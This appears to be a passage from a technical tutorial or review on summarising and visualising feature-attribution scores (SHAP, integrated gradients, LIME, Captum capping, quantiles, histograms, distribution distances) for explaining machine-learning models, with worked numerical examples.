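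The effect also appears in a simple hypothetical model that predicts the log-odds of a disease for 1,000 patients by adding up the effects of independent yes-or-no features. A common symptom adds 0.4 and occurs in 500 patients. A rare mutation adds 5 and occurs in 10. A third feature adds 6 but is present in only one record, perhaps because of a typing error. As in the linear model earlier, each SHAP score is the feature's effect for that patient minus its average effect across all patients. The mutation's average effect is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so carriers score 4.95 and everyone else scores −0.05.

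| Feature | Patients | Score if present | Score if absent | Mean absolute score | Standard deviation | Maximum absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common symptom | 500 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare mutation | 10 | 4.95 | −0.05 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 4.95 |
| Single record | 1 | 5.99 | −0.006 | 0.012 | 0.19 | 5.99 |

The mean absolute score ranks the common symptom as twice as important as the mutation. But for the ten carriers, the mutation multiplies the odds by about 140 relative to the average log-odds, and the symptom by only 1.2. Half of the mutation's mean absolute score comes from the tiny negative scores of the 990 patients without it.

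Ranking by the maximum puts the mutation above the symptom, but the single record above both. Ranking by the standard deviation puts the mutation first, because squaring gives large scores more weight but one extreme case among 1,000 still has limited influence. The right ranking depends on the purpose. Someone simplifying the model might start with the mean, while a doctor who wants to know what could dominate one patient's prediction needs the maximum or the full distribution.

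SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a chart with one dot per input in each feature's row, orders features by mean absolute score by default. According to its guide, this order favours broad average impact over rare but large effects, and users can order by maximum absolute score instead. The plot shows at most ten features by default, so in a model with dozens of features the mutation might not get its own row.

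SHAP's guide *Census income classification with XGBoost* shows the same pattern in real data. It explains a model's predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, for all 32,561 people in the dataset. Capital gains change a few predictions by a large amount, while age changes all of them by a smaller amount. Splitting the data can also reveal this pattern. The SHAP library can fit a decision tree that divides people into groups with different SHAP scores, and on a sample of 2,000 people from the same dataset, the tree separated people with low capital gains from those with high capital gains. In the disease example, averaging the groups separately would give 4.95 for carriers of the mutation and 0.05 for everyone else.

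Averaging absolute scores also serves a different purpose from explaining one prediction, since a feature at its baseline value can score zero on one input and still matter to the model. Koenen and Wright tested how well absolute scores identify the features that matter, using simulated data in which only ten of 20 features affected the target. For each input, they counted how many of those ten were among the ten highest-ranked features. The gradient method, which measured contributions badly in their other tests, separated the two groups almost perfectly when effects were linear. Shapley-based methods were the most reliable of the rest, and they did better than gradients when effects were nonlinear and training sets were large. A high mean absolute gradient can therefore be good evidence that the model uses a feature, even though it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed.

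### Attribution separability across runs

For methods with a random component, the spread of a score over repeated runs shows how precise it is. In the earlier example, a feature scored 2.8, 2.9 and 3.3 in three runs of SHAP, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Whether a ranking is reliable depends on both the spread and the gap between features, so this spread matters little if the next feature scores 1 but could change the ranking if it scores 2.9.

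Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, combine the two. They ask how far down a ranking the features remain distinguishable from each other. Their procedure for one input has five steps:

1. Run the attribution method 50 times with the same settings.
2. Estimate each feature's distribution of scores by placing a small bell curve on each of its 50 scores and averaging the curves.
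3. Rank the features by their average score.
4. Measure the distance between the distributions of two features, p and q.
5. Find the largest k for which the distances among the top k features are all at least 0.9. The ranking is then "k-stable".

The distance in step 4 is one minus the area that the two curves share, divided by the total area that they cover together:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

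It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and averages that differ by Δ, it simplifies to

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A distance of 0.9 then requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. If the two scores vary independently, a single run would reverse the order of such a pair about 3 percent of the time.

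Suppose three features average 3, 2 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The distance is 0.95 between the first two and 0.75 between the last two, so the ranking is 2-stable. A user can trust a single run to put the first feature above the second, but not to order the second and third. The true order of the last two is still not in doubt, because after 50 runs each average has a standard error of only about 0.04, and a gap of 0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

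The experiments used four tabular datasets (Churn, Diabetes, Heart Disease and Mobile) and 50 inputs from each. Conti and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, a random baseline and DiCE, which searches for altered inputs that would change the prediction. They report how often each method's k was at least as high as another's. Because ties count for both methods, the results are easier to read after separating them out. For a random forest model, the comparison between SHAP and LIME works out as follows:

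| Dataset | SHAP has the higher k | Tie | LIME has the higher k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP also outperformed LIME for the three other model types. The shares for those models include values such as 0.97, which 50 inputs can't produce, so the samples were probably smaller. DiCE did poorly. Its k never fell below the random baseline's, but with the random forest it tied with the baseline on 96 percent of the Churn inputs and 82 percent of the Mobile inputs.

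SHAP got perfect results on Churn and Diabetes because the number of samples was large enough for every run to return practically the same scores, so the distributions hardly overlapped. In Müller and colleagues' bean experiment, KernelSHAP's explanations varied much less with 125 samples than with 25, which suggests that fewer samples would have produced a lower k. The framework therefore rates a method together with its settings.

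The number of runs had little effect on the results for SHAP, LIME and DiCE, although five runs appeared to overestimate the distances on Mobile. The threshold mattered more, and lowering it from 0.9 raises k because it allows more overlap. Conti and colleagues say the right value depends on the application.

Conti and colleagues used synthetic data to confirm that k responds to the gaps between features. They generated data from features with known weights, trained a random forest and explained it with LIME. Narrowing the range of the weights from 0.4–1 to 0.8–1 lowered k, as did fitting more features into the same range. A low k can therefore mean that the features really are about equally important, in which case no ranking would be informative. The features in Map B all have the same score, so any amount of noise would make their order arbitrary.

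A group of top features can be distinguished from the rest even when the order within the group is unclear. In another test, Conti and colleagues required only that each of the top k features be clearly separated from each feature outside the group. LIME's top six features on Churn passed for about 60 percent of inputs, while its top four passed for only about 30 percent. Many users would find a reliable set of six features more useful than four features ranked unreliably.

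The distance measure depends on differences in spread as well as in the average. If two features have the same average score but one varies 20 times as much as the other, their distance is 0.94 and they pass the threshold, although neither ranks above the other. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The method also uses each feature's distribution separately, so it doesn't detect when scores move together. If two features score 1.0 and 0.9 in one run and 2.0 and 1.9 in the next, their order stays the same but their distributions overlap.

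Finally, k measures consistency, not accuracy. As Conti and colleagues point out, a method that ignored the model and always returned the same distinct scores would get the highest possible k. Integrated gradients would score just as well because it gives the same map on every run, so users can't use k to choose between it and a deterministic method that is wrong.

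## Quantiles, maxima and percentile cut-offs

A mean or standard deviation depends on the size of every score, so one extreme pixel can shift it. A quantile depends on the order of the scores and on the values near one position in that order. If G(a) is the fraction of scores at or below a, the p-quantile is the smallest score at which G reaches p:

Q(p) = min {a : G(a) ≥ p}.

The median is the 50% quantile, and the quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles. The 99th percentile is the same as the 99% quantile. In a signed map, low quantiles such as the 5% quantile can reveal opposing evidence.

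Software often interpolates between two neighbouring scores instead of picking one. By the definition above, Map A's upper quartile is its eighth-lowest score, 2. The Python library NumPy places it three quarters of the way from the seventh-lowest score to the eighth, at 1.75. The examples below use NumPy's rule. The two rules rarely give very different results for maps with thousands of scores.

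| Map | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Absolute values of A | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Completeness fixes the mean of a map but not its median, so two complete methods can have different medians. Quantiles also resist outliers. Raising one of Map A's scores from 3 to 300 lifts the mean from 0.2 to 29.9 but leaves the median and both quartiles unchanged.

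The median is zero for any map in which more than half the scores are zero, because the zeros are adjacent in sorted order and a block longer than half the list must cover the middle. In the integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits mentioned earlier, for example, the black pixels that score zero make up nearly 80 percent of the image. Both quartiles of these maps are also zero, because less than a quarter of the pixels can have a nonzero score.

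For such maps, the share of zeros and the quantiles of the remaining scores are more informative. In Map C, 90 percent of the scores are zero and the median of the rest is 2. This only works if irrelevant features score exactly zero. If a method gives them a score of 0.0001 instead, a threshold is needed for what counts as zero, and the result depends on that threshold.

However, a median of zero doesn't show that most scores are zero. Map A's median is zero because four of its ten scores are negative, two are zero and four are positive. The median of its absolute scores is 1.5.

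### Why the maximum is a poor yardstick

The maximum tends to grow with the number of features. A larger map has more chances to include an extreme score, even if the distribution behind the scores is the same. For n independent scores from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected maximum is approximately

σ/√2 × (ln(n/2) + 0.577),

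where σ is the standard deviation. Each doubling of the number of features therefore adds about half a standard deviation. A digit image with 784 pixels has an expected maximum of about 4.6 standard deviations, and a 224 × 224 photograph with 50,176 pixels has one of about 7.6. For normal scores the maximum grows more slowly, from about 3.2 to 4.2. The 99% quantile of the underlying distribution doesn't depend on the number of pixels at all.

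The maximum also varies more from sample to sample than quantiles further from the edge. A single map's quantiles are exact, since they come from all of its scores. Sampling error matters when a researcher treats the map as a sample from a wider distribution, for instance to compare the typical score sizes of two methods. The standard approximation for the variance of a sample quantile is

Var(Q(p)) ≈ p(1 − p) / (n f(q)²),

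where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density of the distribution there. The formula follows from two steps. The fraction of n independent scores that fall below q has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Near q, this fraction rises by f(q) for each unit of score, so dividing an error in the fraction by f(q) converts it into an error in the score. Dividing a quantity by f(q) divides its variance by f(q)².

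Binder and colleagues use this formula to argue against scaling maps by the maximum, but their supplement prints the density without the square. This is a mistake, because density is measured per unit of score and only the squared version gives a variance in squared units. The missing square also undermines their argument, because for normal scores the printed formula implies that the error shrinks as p approaches 1. The correct formula implies that the error grows without limit, as they claim.

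The table applies the correct formula to 50,176 independent scores with a standard deviation of 1. That formula doesn't hold at the maximum, so the last two columns use extreme-value approximations.

| Distribution | 99% quantile | Standard error of the 99% quantile | Expected maximum | Standard deviation of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 0.017 | 4.2 | 0.28 |
| Laplace | 2.77 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.91 |

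For Laplace scores, the maximum varies by about 12 percent from map to map, while the 99% quantile varies by about 1 percent. Dividing each map by its maximum adds this 12 percent variation to every later comparison of score sizes. Binder and colleagues raise this objection to the original model-randomisation tests, which scaled maps by their largest absolute score.

Dividing by the maximum can also create a difference between methods whose scores have the same spread. The largest absolute score in the example is about 4.4 for the normal distribution and 8.1 for the Laplace distribution. After scaling, a pixel one standard deviation from zero gets 0.23 in the normal map and 0.12 in the Laplace map.

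Binder and colleagues write that minima and maxima are the only quantile estimates that don't converge to a finite value as the sample grows. This is true of unbounded distributions such as the normal, but attention weights can't exceed 1, so their maximum can't grow indefinitely.

The standard errors above are too small for real images, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the 50,176 pixel scores came from only 196 numbers. If those numbers were independent and normal, the standard error of the 99% quantile would be about 16 times as large, 0.27 instead of 0.017. Even 0.27 is a rough estimate, since the top 1% of 196 numbers is about two numbers. It is safer to compute the quantile separately for each image and measure how much it varies across images.

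### Capping at a percentile

Heatmaps have a practical problem with extreme scores. In 2017, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that a few pixels in a gradient map have much higher values than the average. If the largest value sets the colour scale, the rest of the map can end up almost entirely black. They therefore replaced every value above a high percentile with the value at that percentile, and found the 99th sufficient. For absolute scores and a cap c = Q(0.99), the rule is

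ãᵢ = min(|aᵢ|, c) / c.

In a 224 × 224 map, about 500 pixels then appear at full intensity. Smilkov and colleagues wanted more coherent maps and judged them by eye.

Current software still caps scores, but the rules differ:

- SignXAI, a library for signed explanations, finds the 99th percentile of the absolute scores by default and limits scores to that value in both directions. Zero and all signs stay the same.
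- PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from a Google research group, has one display function for absolute scores and another for signed scores. Both cap at a chosen percentile, and the signed version leaves zero unchanged.
- PyHealth, a library for medical models, has an option that limits signed scores to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles and then rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
- Captum, Meta's attribution library, caps by share of the total score instead of share of the pixels.

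PyHealth's option trims both tails and can move the zero point. In Map A, the 5th and 95th percentiles are −2.55 and 3, so a score of zero becomes 0.46. In Map C, zero stays at 0. In Map B, the two percentiles are equal and the code returns a map of zeros, so ten features that each support the prediction all get a score of zero.

Captum sets a cap on scores with the parameter `outlier_perc`, which defaults to 2. The code sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest and adds them up until the running total reaches 98 percent of the full total. The score at that point becomes the cap. The 2 is therefore a percentage of the total absolute score, though a user could easily take it to mean the top 2 percent of pixels. The cap affects about 0.5 percent of pixels when scores are normally distributed and about 0.3 percent when they follow a Laplace distribution, because the largest Laplace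 scores account for more of the total.

The two kinds of cap can give very different pictures. Take two maps with 1,000 pixels each. In the first, 985 pixels score 0.1 and 15 score 1. The second is the same except that five of the 15 score 100.

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total in the top five pixels | 4% | 82% |
| Maximum | 1 | 100 |
| Square root of the second moment | 0.16 | 7.07 |
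| 99% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| Scores after a 99th-percentile cap | 0.1 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 |
| Scores after Captum's default cap | 0.1 and 1 | 0.001, 0.01 and 1 |

The percentile cap makes the two maps identical, although five pixels hold most of the total in the second. A comparison of how strongly two methods concentrate their scores would therefore miss this difference. Captum's rule preserves it because each of the five pixels holds more than 2 percent of the total, so the cap equals their score of 100. But the other 995 pixels then nearly vanish from the heatmap, which capping was supposed to prevent.

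Second-moment normalisation also handles this example poorly. Its divisor rises 45-fold between the two maps, which is less than the maximum does but far more than the 99% quantile does. The quantile is steadier here but fails on sparse maps. If fewer than 1% of the pixels have nonzero scores, the 99% quantile of the absolute scores is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. SignXAI's code then returns the raw scores, so some maps in a batch could be on a different scale from the rest.

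Captum can also draw positive and negative scores in separate panels, each with its own cap. This hides their relative strength, as scaling the two signs separately does. The option that shows both signs together avoids this problem by using one cap for the whole map.

Capping also breaks completeness. In the second map, the scores sum to 608.5 before the percentile cap and 113.5 after it, even without the final division. Researchers should therefore compute summary statistics before capping and use the capped scores only for display.

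### Percentile masks

A percentile mask hides features that score below a chosen quantile. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* documents one for images, with a default threshold of 0.5, the median. The mask draws the parts of the image that score at or below the threshold at 20 percent opacity.

The number of features that a percentile mask selects does not measure the strength of the evidence. A top-5% mask on a 224 × 224 map selects about 2,509 pixels if no scores tie at the threshold. If every score were a thousand times smaller, the mask would select the same pixels. An image that raises the output by 10 logits and one that raises it by 0.01 can therefore produce masks that are the same size and look equally certain.

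When scores are tied, the percentile alone does not determine how many pixels a mask selects. In a non-negative map with more than 95 percent zeros, the 95% quantile is zero. A mask that keeps scores above this threshold selects fewer than 5 percent of the pixels, while one that keeps scores at or above it selects the whole image. In Map B, where all scores are equal, a mask that hides scores at or below the median hides every pixel.

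One remedy is to take the percentiles from many maps at once. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that exaggerates whatever a chosen neuron or class output responds to in a photograph. The method will produce striking changes even when the feature is absent. For example, it could exaggerate "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, although the model detected nothing like a bus. An attribution mask limits the changes to regions that matter for the output.

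Scaling each attribution map by its own values would defeat this purpose. The paper gives the example of an image full of bananas, in which scaling plays down each banana because there are so many. In an image with no bananas, the same scaling amplifies trivial scores, and the two masks can look alike. *Feature Accentuation* instead pools the scores from a large set of natural images and takes two percentiles of the pool, P₁ and P₂. The opacity of a location with score u is

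- 0 if u ≤ P₁,
- (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if u lies between them,
- 1 if u ≥ P₂.

A mask can now cover a whole image or none of it. For example, pooling the 30 scores of Maps A, B and C gives an 80th percentile of 0.2 and a 90th percentile of 2. With these as P₁ and P₂, Map A shows three features fully and one at 44 percent opacity, Map C shows one feature, and Map B shows none.

Map B accounts for the same rise of 2 logits as the other two, but its evidence is spread over so many features that none passes the threshold. A pooled mask can therefore show that individual scores are small, but an empty mask doesn't mean that the total evidence is weak. The result also depends on which images are in the pool, and pooling only makes sense for scores in the same units.

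## Histograms, density plots and distances between distributions

Quantiles describe a distribution at a few chosen points. A histogram shows all of it at once, by dividing the range of scores into intervals called bins and counting the scores in each. The result depends on where the bins start and how wide they are. If each bin includes its lower edge, and the last bin its upper edge too, Map A gives these counts:

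| Bins | Scores per bin, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Width 2, starting at −4 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |
| Width 2, starting at −3 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Width 1, centred on whole numbers | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 |

Only the bins of width 1 keep the zeros separate. With bins starting at −3, the middle bin combines two features that oppose the prediction with two that have no effect. With bins starting at −4, the zeros share a bin with a score of 1, so they look like mild support. A histogram of signed scores should therefore give zero its own bin.

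Software often sets the width by a formula. The Freedman–Diaconis rule uses the distance between the quartiles and the number of scores d:

width = 2 × (upper quartile − lower quartile) / ∛d.

This gives 2.55 for Map A, or three bins. The quartiles of the earlier digit maps are both zero, so the bin width is also zero and the rule is unusable.

A density curve replaces the bins with a smooth line. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve K on every score and averages them:

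f(a) = (1 / dh) × [K((a − a₁)/h) + … + K((a − a_d)/h)].

The bandwidth h is the width of each bell curve. A small bandwidth leaves a separate bump at every score, and a large one merges distinct peaks.

Smoothing can also show density at scores that a method never returned. A common rule sets the bandwidth to the standard deviation divided by the fifth root of d, which gives about 0.4 for Map C. Nine of the ten bell curves are centred on zero, so half of each lies below it. The density curve therefore has 45 percent of its area over negative scores, although Map C has no negative scores. A smaller bandwidth narrows this region but leaves its area at 45 percent. For Map B the rule gives a bandwidth of zero, so there is no curve to draw.

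### Spikes at zero and logarithmic axes

A spike at zero can flatten the rest of a histogram. In the digit maps, about 627 of the 784 pixels score zero. If the other 157 fall evenly into 40 bins, each bin holds about four. On a chart where the bar at zero is 10 centimetres tall, the other bars are less than a millimetre tall.

A logarithmic count axis makes the small bars visible, at about a fifth of the height of the spike. But bar heights are no longer proportional to counts, so a reader could easily underestimate how many scores are zero. It is simpler to state the share of zeros in the text and plot only the nonzero scores.

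A wide range of scores causes a similar problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) plots attribution scores for a language model's internal components instead of its input features. In one of its two tests, the positive tail reaches about 1.2, while the middle half of the scores lies within 0.0003 of zero. A linear histogram with 100 bins between 0 and 1.2 would have bins 0.012 wide, so the whole middle half would fall into the bins next to zero and its shape would not be visible.

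The paper therefore shows the data twice, from the 1st to the 99th percentile on a logarithmic scale and from the 25th to the 75th on a linear scale. Even the wider range omits the most extreme 2 percent of components, which include those with the largest scores.

An ordinary logarithmic axis can't show signed scores, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. A symmetric logarithmic axis is linear near zero and logarithmic further out in both directions. SHAP offers one as an option for its plots. Combined with bins that look equally wide on the axis, it can change the apparent shape of a distribution. For normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the shares are:

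| Bin | −10 to −1 | −1 to −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scores | 16% | 30% | 8% | 30% | 16% |

The histogram has two peaks with a dip at zero, even though the scores are densest there. The dip appears because the middle bin covers a much shorter range of scores than its neighbours.

### Violin and beeswarm plots

A violin plot draws a density curve and its mirror image, so that several distributions fit side by side. It has the same smoothing problems as a density plot, and it shows rare, large scores poorly. In the earlier disease example, 10 of 1,000 patients carried a mutation that scored 4.95, and everyone else scored −0.05. With the bandwidth rule above, the bulge for the carriers is practically invisible because it is only about 1 percent as wide as the bulge for the rest.

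SHAP's software guide *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* describes a violin plot that draws outliers as separate points, since a density estimated from only a few scores is inaccurate. The guide also describes a layered violin plot, which divides a feature's values into percentile slices, draws a smoothed shape for each slice and stacks the shapes in different colours. The order of the layers from the inside out has no meaning.

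In a beeswarm plot, the score sets each dot's horizontal position, and dots that would overlap pile up vertically. The ten carriers would appear as a small cluster far to the right. SHAP's guide recommends the dot plot as an exact representation of the data without kernel smoothing. The horizontal positions are exact, but the heights of the piles depend on binning, at least in shapiq, a library whose beeswarm is based on SHAP's and sorts the scores into 100 bins before stacking them.

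The colour of a dot in a beeswarm usually shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. *InstaSHAP* (2025) compares beeswarms with shape functions, which plot a feature's score against its value, and argues that colour is too imprecise to replace the missing feature-value axis. It also objects to using the same red and blue for high and low feature values that SHAP uses for positive and negative scores. For readers who can't inspect every shape function, it suggests removing the colour or just reporting the variance of the scores.

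Losing the axis matters because the density of the dots depends on the data as well as the model. An early presentation of the plot, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), points out that the density in the row for age shows how common different ages are in the dataset. A pile of dots at one score can mean that many people are the same age, or that the model treats a wide range of ages alike. If the score is a smooth function g of the feature's value x, each value contributes

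(density of x) / |g′(x)|

to the density at the score g(x). A tall pile can come from a large numerator or a small denominator.

### The shape that each method should produce

Simulated data removes this ambiguity, because the researcher knows both the distribution of each feature and its effect. Koenen and Wright used the process

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise.

X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 with 40 percent probability and 0 otherwise. The noise is standard normal.

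The contributions should have the same distribution shapes as these terms. Those of X₁ and X₂ should each form a bell curve, and those of X₄ should form two separate peaks. X₃² should produce mostly small scores and fewer large ones. By the formula above, its density is highest near 0, drops by half at 1 because the squares of negative X₃ values don't exceed 1, and is zero above 4.

Koenen and Wright trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases and drew violin plots of the scores for 1,000 test cases. They sorted the methods into four groups: plain gradients, methods with an implicit fixed reference, methods with a chosen reference, and Shapley-based methods. The table gives the scores that representative methods would return if the network had learned the process perfectly.

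| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Always 1 | Always 1 | Uniform from −2 to 4 | Always 1 |
| Gradient × input | Bell curve around 0 | Bell curve around 2 | 0 to 8, mostly low | 0 or 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Bell curve around 0 | Bell curve around 2 | 0 to 4, mostly low | 0 or 1 |
| Integrated gradients, average baseline | Bell curve around 0 | Bell curve around 0 | −0.25 to 3.75, mostly low | −0.4 or 0.6 |
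| Shapley-based | Bell curve around 0 | Bell curve around 0 | −1 to 3, mostly low | −0.4 or 0.6 |

The violin plots broadly matched these shapes. Besides the scores near 1 mentioned earlier, the gradient method gave almost uniform scores for X₃. SmoothGrad reduced the variation but kept the same pattern. Neither method's scores were distributed like a contribution.

Gradient times input produced the expected shapes, and Koenen and Wright describe its result as precisely the expected distribution. For X₃ this can be true only up to scale, because the derivative of X₃² is 2X₃, and multiplying by the input gives 2X₃², twice the true contribution. A reader who looked only at the outline of the violin plot would miss the factor of two.

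LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in this network. The positive-only rule turns negative scores into zeros, so the lower half of the bell curve for X₁ becomes a spike at zero. For X₂ the rule would affect only about 2 percent of cases, and the violin would hardly change. Versions of the rule that favour positive relevance but keep negative relevance stretch the positive side and compress the negative side.

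Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zero to the average input moved the distributions of X₂, X₃ and X₄ downward. The distribution of X₁ did not move because the average of X₁ is already zero.

Unlike Shapley-based scores, scores with an average-input baseline don't always centre on zero. For example, the average of X₃ is 0.5, so this baseline subtracts 0.5² = 0.25 from each score. Shapley-based methods subtract the average of X₃², which is 1. A violin centred away from zero can therefore indicate a nonlinear effect even if the baseline is the average input.

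### Agreement up to shift and scale

For X₁, X₂ and X₄, the contribution methods in the table differ at most by a constant. That constant can reverse a ranking. Take a test case with X₁ = 0.8, X₂ = 2.1, X₃ = 0.5 and X₄ = 1, and assume a perfect model:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Order by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 1 | X₂, X₄, X₁, X₃ |
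| Shapley-based | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.75 | 0.6 | X₁, X₃, X₄, X₂ |

X₂ moves from first place to last. But across many test cases, the two methods' scores for any one feature have a correlation of exactly 1, because subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

Koenen and Wright argue that this explains much of the "disagreement problem", the finding that popular attribution methods rank features differently. They reproduced the problem on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will be charged again. Apart from plain gradients, the methods' scores for each feature were highly correlated across people, but the feature rankings for individual people often differed.

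They then tested the argument on a larger set of simulations with 12 features whose separate effects add up. For every feature, they computed the correlation between its true effect and its score over 1,000 test cases, and repeated each setting 200 times. The effects were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and some simulations used categorical features.

Plain gradients did badly, as expected from the design, because the gradient of a linear effect is the same in every case. Any variation in the score is therefore error, and its correlation with the effect is arbitrary. For some categorical features the correlation was negative. LRP rules that weight positive and negative relevance differently also did poorly.

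The other methods mostly agreed when the researchers standardised the continuous features before training and used a common encoding for the categorical ones. Standardising moves each feature's average to zero, so a zero baseline becomes an average baseline. Without standardisation, methods with a fixed zero reference got worse as the effects became more complex. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with an average reference had consistently high correlations, as did the Shapley-based methods.

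In another simulation, four features each had a weak, medium or strong effect (weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1). Methods with a chosen reference and Shapley-based methods recovered the effects in every setting, and the Shapley-based methods tended to do better on weak and medium effects. Gradient times input reached only moderate correlations when the effects were nonlinear.

Some of the missing correlation may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods, because even accurate attributions will not match the true effects if the network has learned the wrong function. With standardised inputs, the networks explained 91 percent of the variance in the target for linear effects but only 60 percent for discontinuous ones.

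Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement, but the simulations support only the narrower claim that methods can agree on how a feature's score varies between cases and still disagree on rankings. Correlation ignores shift and scale, so it can't measure how much of the disagreement they cause. Measuring that would require removing the shifts and comparing the rankings again. Baselines also can't be the whole explanation. Methods with an average reference did clearly worse than Shapley-based methods in the earlier test of separating ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones, although their correlations had been almost identical.

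The data were also unusually favourable to agreement. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they used only fully connected networks and simple synthetic tables without correlated features or interactions. In a purely additive model, a feature's effect depends only on its own value, whereas in the earlier model that returns the smaller of two numbers, it also depends on the other input. With a zero baseline, if the first of two positive inputs is larger, its integrated gradients score is always 0 but its Shapley-based score varies, so no single shift and scale can turn one set of scores into the other.

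### Column importance in relational databases

Histograms of real attribution scores often have a tall bar near zero. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared four methods on relational databases, which store information in linked tables. The databases covered clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, and had 21 to 140 columns. The researchers trained two types of network on one regression and one classification task per database.

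Each method gives a column a single score for the whole dataset:

- Single-column ablation replaces the column's values with their average or most frequent value and measures the average absolute change in the predictions.
- Monte Carlo sampling and KernelSHAP are two ways of approximating Shapley values for the same kind of change.
- Mask learning gives every column a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to preserve the predictions while using few columns.

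Levi-Yosefi and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores, applied min-max scaling, binned the results and plotted the share of columns in each bin. Most methods gave very low scores to the vast majority of columns. Mask learning was the exception in regression tasks, where it placed considerably more columns between 0.9 and 1. The researchers attribute this difference to mask learning's aim of finding a jointly sufficient set of columns, which makes each column more or less in or out of the set.

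Min-max scaling probably exaggerates the spike near zero. If one column scores 10 and the rest score between 0.5 and 1, scaling puts the rest between 0 and 0.053. They all fall in the lowest of ten bins, even though some are twice as important as others. The histogram shows that most columns are unimportant compared with the top one, but together they could still matter a lot.

Methods with similar histograms can also favour different columns. The spike near zero appeared in both regression and classification tasks, but the methods agreed much less on classification. The researchers showed this with a second plot, which orders the columns by combined importance and marks each method's score. The scores stayed close together and fell steeply in regression tasks but were more scattered in classification tasks.

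The tied scores from mask learning also distorted its rankings. According to all four methods, one of the networks that predicted a driver's average finishing position relied most on the finishing order in past races. Mask learning gave that column the maximum score of 1, but several other columns had the same score, and breaking the tie alphabetically put it fourth.

Single-column ablation and the two Shapley approximations often gave similar rankings and distributions. Because ablation also ran a median of 9.3 times faster than KernelSHAP, Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest it as a substitute in many settings. They also warn against relying only on tests that remove or keep the top columns. In one regression task, KernelSHAP and mask learning chose noticeably different columns, yet the effect on the predictions was about the same.

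### Three distances

A distance reduces the difference between two distributions to one number. Three common choices are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. KS and Wasserstein use the cumulative distributions F and G, which give the fraction of scores at or below each value.

The KS distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

KS = max |F(a) − G(a)|.

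The Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

W = ∫ |F(a) − G(a)| da.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is also called the earth mover's distance because it equals the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. For two maps with the same number of features, it is the average absolute difference between their scores after both lists are sorted and paired in order.

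The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the shares of scores in each bin. If P and Q are the two lists of shares and M is their average, then

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ).

It ranges from 0 for identical shares to ln 2, about 0.693, when the distributions have no bin in common.

For Maps B and C, the gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.9 from 0 to 0.2, because nine of Map C's scores are zero and none of Map B's are. From 0.2 to 2, the gap is 0.1. The KS distance is therefore 0.9, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36. The table compares all three maps, using bins that start at 0 and extend in both directions.

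| Maps | KS | Wasserstein | JS, bins of width 0.5 | JS, bins of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 1.64 | 0.423 | 0.693 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.693 |

Maps B and C are the most different pair by KS distance and the most similar by Wasserstein distance. The KS distance reflects the fact that 90 percent of the scores differ, but not that they differ by only 0.2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps is close to its minimum with wide bins and at its maximum with narrow ones. Researchers can use density curves instead of bins, as *UnpredictaBench* (2026) does when it tests language models on producing random samples, but the result then depends on the bandwidth.

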